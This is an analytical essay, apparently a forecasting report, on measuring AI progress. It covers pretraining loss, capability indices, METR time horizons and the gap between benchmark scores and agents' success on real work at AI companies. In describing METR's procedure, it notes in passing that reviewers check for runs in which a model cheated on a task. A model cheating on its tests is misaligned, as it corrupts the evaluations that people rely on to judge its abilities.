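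OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures, and the table converts them into perplexities and probabilities.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
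| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's predicted 1.94, at least partly because code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

The biggest limitation of pretraining loss is that it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the index score of OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153, an improvement that the loss did not reflect.

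*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. (Epoch AI's September figures are closer together, at about 129 and 147.) On the mock AIME, GPT-4o scored 6% and o3 scored 84%. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The near-equal losses also fit Nesov's theory that OpenAI built both models on the same pretrained network. So reinforcement learning, together with the longer reasoning it makes useful, can add about 20 points to the capability score, or well over a year of progress at the current rate, without making the underlying model better at prediction.

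Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much index scores rise without lower loss. It fits a formula that predicts a model's score from its loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov doubts that the exact share applies to the strongest closed models.

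In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. But the new line is fitted to only a few models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. If so, the faster decline would last only until OpenAI had used up its backlog of improvements.

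Epoch AI's index didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. That is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on either measure alone.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own figures may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A model can also get better at predicting code because its developer trained it on more code. For a similar reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training sets using ten easy benchmarks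 instead of loss, although the results were noisier. Ivanov's results are more reassuring, since he got about the same answer whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he is more cautious about using it to set limits. As Lorica explains, a cap on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

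Loss has the same threshold problem as the index. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could say only afterward that groundbreaking mathematics arrived at a loss of about 0.76.

### Is a model that passes every test generally intelligent?

Most benchmark questions are short, state clearly what counts as an answer, and can be graded by a computer. These features make it cheap to test hundreds of models, but they also make tasks suitable for reinforcement learning, so benchmarks tend to cover the abilities that developers find easiest to improve. A capable employee also has to work out what a vague request means, decide which problem matters, persuade colleagues, and remember what went wrong last month. A model could do very well on every test in the index and still be bad at these things.

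Benchmark scores may measure more than separate skills, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If each benchmark measured a separate skill, a single number per model would predict scores badly. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, six models from four companies had index scores between 140 and 141, and all six scored between 69% and 78% on the mock AIME. One common factor, or general ability, therefore seems to explain much of the variation between models. If it does, it should also help on tasks that nobody has tested, just as a person who does well on several unrelated exams will probably do well on another.

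The common factor is real but leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained, even within mathematics. Seven models with index scores between 136 and 137 scored from 22% to 51% on the same AIME questions. The index and the AIME results also agree partly because the index is calculated from scores that include AIME. Models differ greatly in training compute, which improves many abilities at once, so skills can rise together across models without depending on one another.

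A more basic problem is that a common factor can only explain differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. If every model scores zero on an ability, the scores don't vary, and no statistical analysis of them can reveal that the ability is missing. The correlation between existing tests is good evidence about similar tasks, but weak evidence about an ability that current models lack altogether.

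Mathematics is the most encouraging case for benchmarks. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so high scores did carry over to research that no benchmark covered. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having original insights. Unlike most work, mathematical research produces results that a computer can often check for correctness.

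## How long a task can AI complete, and where does that trend lead?

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score because it is measured in hours of human work. Someone extending METR's trend can choose a familiar threshold, such as a month of full-time work, whereas nobody knows what a model with an index score of 170 would be able to do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The test suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take people about 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

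1. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours.
2. An AI model with suitable tools attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits an S-curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
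4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. From this, METR (2026) derives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, for example, it is

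80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Those values imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 64% chance of completing a task half as long as its 50% horizon and a 36% chance of completing one twice as long, so the horizon is not a sharp limit.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, though people often take it to be how long an AI can work on its own. The AI's working time doesn't enter the calculation, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long list of short jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do one each.

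The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model often gets the same result every time it tries a given task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a given task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve were right. So if an agent fails, running it again helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest.

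### From seconds to a working week

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The newest models seemed to be improving faster than the seven-month trend, but there were too few of them to be sure.

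In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024.

Models soon exceeded what version 1.1 could reliably measure, too. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks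 that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
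| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about 40 hours |

The Opus 4.5 figure comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The rows draw on three versions of the suite, so small differences between them mean little. The last two values are much less certain than the others. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the later estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the specific number literally.

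### Extrapolating from one measurement

A horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, so reaching it would take log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that would take about 14 months, until April 2027. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take 27 months, until May 2028.

The next table repeats the calculation using the two ends of the interval. The last column gives each case's predicted horizon for September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6, first at the fast rate and then at the slow rate.

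| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed | Work-month at 3.6 months each | Work-month at 7 months each | Predicted for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | August 2027 | January 2029 | 20 or 11 hours |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2027 | May 2028 | 46 or 24 hours |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 254 or 132 hours |

The uncertainty in this one measurement shifts the date by 13 months at the fast rate and 26 months at the slow rate, as much as choosing between the two rates does.

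Later models narrowed the range considerably. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is close to the 46 hours predicted by the central estimate and the fast rate. It is far below every prediction that starts from 66 hours, the top of the interval, so that figure was almost certainly too high. This isn't an independent test of the 3.6-month rate, since METR estimated that rate after Astra came out. But the four-month rate that METR had found by January 2026 predicts 40 hours. A more precise comparison isn't possible, because Astra's figure is a rounded "about a work week" from a different set of tasks.

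Starting again from Astra gives April 2027 at the fast rate, the same as before, and November 2027 at the slow one.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough to test it. Cotra counts 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model usually fails and many that it usually completes. When there are too few that it usually fails, the data give a lower bound on the horizon but only a weak upper bound. The top of the interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

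METR responded by adding longer tasks, but this makes it even harder to measure how long humans take. Paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is very expensive, so METR often has to estimate the time instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that 29% of the human times in version 1.1 were expert estimates, used because METR had too few successful attempts or none. These estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the November suite, most of the human times are estimates.

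Even the measured times could be wrong in either direction. METR thinks they are probably too long, because its testers are new to each task. But METR averages only the successful attempts. If slower people are more likely to give up, the average comes mainly from faster people and is too short.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much these problems matter by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation:

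- Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is so stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, would move the work-month date by just over four months at the fast rate.

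An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have used stronger testers on harder tasks. If so, the human times for long tasks are too short relative to the rest, and horizons are growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. The estimated times for long tasks could also easily be too high or too low as a group.

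### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty depends on human time, using one flexible curve for all 26 models. On tasks they had left out of the fit, this curve predicted success better than a straight line did by all twelve of their accuracy measures.

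Their curve rises fairly steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods produce nearly the same estimates. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to hours, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling. The steady rise therefore doesn't depend on whether human time is a perfect measure of difficulty.

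But their finding matters a great deal for extrapolation, because nobody knows the curve's shape beyond 30 hours. It could flatten again if 400-hour software projects are only slightly harder for AI than 40-hour ones, because they mostly contain more of the same kind of work. A small improvement would then multiply the horizon by ten. If 400-hour projects require something current models lack, the curve could instead be very steep there, and the horizon would barely move for a long time even as the models improved.

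### What happens at higher reliability

An employer would rarely accept an agent that fails half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how reliability depends on task length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human work, however much it has already done. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

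chance of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, 25% on a 24-hour task and 12.5% on a 36-hour task. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × log₂(1 ÷ p)

In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon h, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h, or about one seventieth. The next table compares the model with METR's curve for GPT-5.

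| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

Both figures in the 99% row are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could change the result. METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a similar trend to the others. If they do, and if Ord's model is right, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which is 22 months at the fast rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of one work-month would have a 99% horizon of 2.4 hours.

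GPT-5's 80% horizon was shorter than a constant failure rate predicts, but the rate could still be constant within each task, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a 50% horizon of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at 38 minutes and to 50% at 2.6 hours. Given that 50% horizon, Ord's formula would put the 80% horizon at 50 minutes. So the success curve alone can't show whether the failure rate is constant within each task.

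*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to separate the two effects using repeated runs of the same task in METR's data. It assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and it lists several other possible sources of bias, including errors in the human times. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an exponential decline like Ord's with METR's curve on mathematical puzzles, and found that the two ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of about the same size. The choice of curve makes little difference to a 50% horizon but becomes important for very long tasks. On tasks 14 times as long as its horizon, an agent with GPT-5's value of β would succeed about one time in ten, while an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed about one time in 16,000.

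### Exponential or faster?

The estimated doubling time has fallen from seven months to four and then to 3.6. Progress may have sped up once, when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, which would fit Epoch AI's finding that two straight lines predicted its capability data best. Alternatively, the doubling time may keep shrinking, as the AI Futures Project assumes in its preferred forecasts. The difference between 4 and 3.6 months is too small to show which explanation is right, especially since METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

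The line in *AI 2027*, an early version of the faster curve, overshot by projecting a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the LessWrong user β-redex argued in a comment on tdo's thread that this was strong evidence against the whole approach, because no model was likely to have eight times that horizon by December. No model did, and even Opus 4.6, two months into 2026, had an 80% horizon of only about an hour by METR's first estimate. However, its 50% horizon was five times that of GPT-5 after six months, which is faster growth than any of METR's published rates. A forecaster could therefore have concluded that progress was accelerating from the 50% horizons alone, or that it was not from the 80% horizons alone.

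The next table extends the trend from GPT-6 Astra with three different assumptions. In each case, the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Horizon at 50% | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | April 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | September 2028 | December 2029 | March 2032 |

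All three curves reach a task length of one work-month in the same calendar month, so data from the next six months probably won't show which one is right. By the time the curves clearly diverge, METR would need tasks that take people most of a year. Jonas Moss argued in early 2026 that METR's data couldn't distinguish the possible trajectories, and the measurements have become noisier since.

METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. That is a reason not to fit such a curve, since the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential and gives almost no information about where it will level off. But it isn't evidence that growth will continue, because the limits on compute and reinforcement learning could slow progress later without affecting the data so far.

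In Ord's model, if the failure rate halves every few months, the horizon doubles every few months but never becomes infinite, because the failure rate never reaches zero. An infinite horizon would require an agent to notice its errors and repair them before they ruin the project. People do this on long projects, though not perfectly. The case for a faster-than-exponential curve is stronger if models are learning this skill than if they are only making fewer mistakes.

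### Would any horizon be long enough?

If AGI has to handle tasks of every length, as the AI Futures Project assumes, no finite horizon is enough. Cotra suggests that a finite horizon might be enough, because longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split between several people because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to split, and teams almost always break up projects that take years. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle software projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others doing the pieces.

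She doubts this would work completely. People on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. Some work, such as a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture, may not divide at all. But even a two-month threshold is only about 330 hours, which the steady trend from GPT-6 Astra reaches in August 2027.

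Doing this "consistently" is much harder. If an agent divides a 2,000-hour project into 25 tasks of 80 hours and has a 50% chance of completing each, the chance that all 25 succeed is about one in 34 million. With a 99% chance on each task, it is 78%. Under Ord's model, a 99% horizon of 80 hours requires a 50% horizon of about 5,500 hours, which the steady trend reaches only in October 2028. A shorter horizon could be enough if agents could detect failed tasks and retry them. Software tests often make failures easy to detect, but METR's repeated runs suggest that a second attempt by the same model will often fail too.

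If long projects divide well, human working time also becomes a worse measure of difficulty, since a year-long project takes that long mostly because there is a lot of work to do. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year might take a team a few weeks, so horizons measured this way would be shorter and would probably grow more slowly.

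These thresholds cover only software and closely related work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Models did worse than people on the judgement-heavy tasks in METR's November update, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter horizons in company data on real work. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its date depends on the fields with the shortest horizons. At the fast rate, a field reaches any threshold a year later if its horizon is ten times shorter, and three years later if it is a thousand times shorter.

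## Do benchmark trends carry over to real work?

GPT-6 Astra has a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Yet in October 2026, agents inside OpenAI, which makes Astra, finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help. A forecaster who extends the benchmark trend may be starting from too high a level, using too fast a growth rate, or both. These two errors have very different effects on the forecast date.

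### Why a job is harder than a test

When METR published its first time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it said that the agents of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how their growing abilities related to real-world impact. The newsletter Understanding AI argued in April 2026 that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are much tidier than a lot of human work.

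Suppose a manager asks an engineer to make the weekly sales report faster. The engineer first has to find out whether the problem is that the program takes an hour to run or that the report arrives two days late. The delay may come from a database that another team owns, and someone on that team may remember why the obvious fix failed last year. Once the new version is running, an error in it may go unnoticed for months. A benchmark version of this task would supply the slow program, a target running time and an automatic test, so an AI could excel at it and still be unable to do the engineer's whole job.

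Some of these obstacles would also stop a skilled contractor on their first day, and a company can remove a few of them by giving agents access to its documents and messages. But employees learn from each project, which current models mostly don't do.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI

The best evidence comes from AI companies' records of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

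OpenAI released newer figures in November, for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

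In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates are consistent with this claim, because a system can meet that definition and still fail most of the day-long tasks that researchers give it to do alone.

It's hard to tell how much of the rise in success rates came from better agents, because researchers also changed what they delegated. If they learned which tasks agents do well, success rates would have risen even with the same agents. But OpenAI also found that researchers delegated more high-level and long tasks over the year. If the tasks within each time band also got harder, the table understates the improvement.

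### Naam's comparison

Naam compared the companies' records with METR's trend. Because METR hasn't measured every model that employees use, Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then compared this estimate with the length of task at which the same company's agents succeed 80% of the time in real use. For matching models, the estimated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which Naam took from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The original *AI 2027* forecast gave ratios of 111 and 114.

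The ratios are even larger if the benchmark figure is for the best model available from any company on September 1, 2026. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for that model, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes, by division) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

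Naam's article responds to three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate a horizon. The index doesn't seem to create the gap, because METR's direct measurement of Astra gives almost the same ratio. If Astra's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 7 hours, which is 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

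Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead couldn't explain the 33-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own work, but it matters for dating AGI, because the leading company would probably build it first. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the estimate, and nobody can convert the percentage into a time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. So outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic's agents do much better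 at real work than the other companies' agents.

The third objection is that some tasks employees delegate are impossible, for example because the agent lacks permission to use a system. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is 5.7 times as long as the 94% horizon. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

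The human times may also distort the comparison, because METR's testers are new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced employee who needs a tenth of the time, a task that METR would rate at seven hours would count as less than one hour at OpenAI. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were also impossible, the two effects together would account for a 57-fold gap. That is more than the 33-fold gap Naam found for matching models, but less than the 133-fold gap for the best model available. Nobody has published the speed difference or the share of impossible tasks for OpenAI's tasks, but the calculation shows that agents need not be 33 times worse at real work than at equivalent benchmark tasks. The gap still matters to employers, who care about how long the work would take an experienced employee.

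### Tasks that need judgement

METR has begun to test work that its original suite left out. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments.

According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading arguments. The summary also quotes METR as rating newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both judgments can be right only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful in practice. The ratings are therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they are ready to design evaluations for real use.

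Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" also can't give a growth rate, since nobody knows how far apart they are. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. For now, easily scored tests are far more common. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, while METR ran only a few tests of its own. In one of them, Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

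### Does AI make experienced developers faster?

A more direct way to measure usefulness is to time people with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

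One of the main models they used was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can complete benchmark tasks of about an hour half the time, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Even so, it was no help, on average, to people who already knew the code well.

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 and published early results the following February. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, so neither result was conclusive. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks to avoid working without AI. It also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once.

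### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, in a paper of the same name. It consists of 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

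In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on an index of projects that clients had paid for, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Because the projects were paid work and people judged the quality of the results, these scores are hard to dismiss as success on artificial problems. But the index leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, so it doesn't test some of the things that make jobs difficult.

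Even on this test, Astra does much worse than its METR horizon would suggest. Half of the projects took the professionals more than 11.5 hours. With a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's curve, Astra should succeed at about 73% of projects of that length, not 21%. A 21% success rate at 11.5 hours implies a horizon of about 2.2 hours, or 18 times shorter. This estimate is rough because it treats every project as median length and applies a curve from software tasks to very different work.

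### A constant gap or a widening one?

If horizons on real work are shorter than benchmark horizons by a constant factor, every milestone arrives later by the same amount. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap adds about 18 months, and a 133-fold gap adds about 25. If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. This conclusion depends on the level of reliability, as the success rates in OpenAI's November figures help show. The next table fits a curve like METR's to the two time bands, separately for March and October, treating tasks in the shorter band as 2.8 hours long and those in the longer band as 5.7 hours. It then extends the growth between those months to a work-month of 167 hours.

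| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Reaches a work-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The same four percentages lead to dates twelve years apart because success fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. Agents had become much better at longer tasks, but more of their remaining failures seemed to have little to do with length. Such failures could come from missing information, misunderstood requests or impossible tasks, and an agent can't reach 80% success without avoiding most of them.

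The 80% row is much weaker than the other. It depends on extrapolating the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes, although the shortest tasks in the data take two hours. Its October value is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, which gives some support to the level but not to the growth rate. Small changes in the mix of tasks could change that rate a lot.

At 50% success, there is little sign that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. A doubling time of five months is longer than METR's 3.6 months, but if the curve had kept GPT-5's slope in both months, the rise in the two bands would imply doubling times of 3.7 and 3.0 months. The available figures can't distinguish between these rates.

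Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen about as fast as scores on ordinary benchmarks. They went from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, a gain of 3.3 in log-odds. FrontierMath's best score gained about 3.7 between August 2025 and September 2026, and a typical test in the Epoch index gains about 2.8 a year. But the Remote Labor Index's starting score is based on only six successful projects, and much of the gain came from one model, Fable 5.2. If we use Astra's 21% as the endpoint instead, the gain is 2.3, which is still fast but somewhat slower than on a typical benchmark.

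Internal records from two companies and results from freelance projects provide strong evidence that AI performance on real work lags well behind benchmark performance. The evidence that it also improves more slowly is much weaker, and comes mainly from the 80% horizon at one company over a few months. Forecasters interested in agents that succeed about half the time, with people checking the results, can reasonably keep the benchmark growth rate and add a year or two to the date. If their definition of AGI requires work that nobody needs to check, the benchmark trend is a much less reliable guide.

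## How does a fixed model differ from an agent that keeps learning?

AI may do worse on real work than on benchmarks partly because real work benefits more from experience. A new employee may be slower than an AI agent in the first week and far more useful after six months. The agent will still do the job about as well as when it started, unless its developer releases a better model or someone improves its instructions. The tests behind METR's time horizon, like most benchmarks, start the model fresh on each task, so their trends don't measure how much learning on the job matters.

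### A model's working day

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its billing software, and an engineer asks it to find out why some invoices show the wrong tax. A program called a harness puts the request, some standing instructions and the agent's saved notes into the model's context window. The model reads them and writes tokens, some of which form a command, such as one to run the tests. The harness carries out the command and adds the output to the context. The model reads the output too and writes the next command, and this repeats until the job is done.

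At eleven, the agent discovers that the test server reports false errors unless someone restarts it first. From then on, it restarts the server before every test, but its parameters haven't changed since nine. The discovery exists only as text in this session's context window, and the thousands of other copies of the model running that morning have no access to it.

The window also fills up quickly. If the agent writes 50 tokens a second, a million-token window lasts

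1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5 hours 33 minutes

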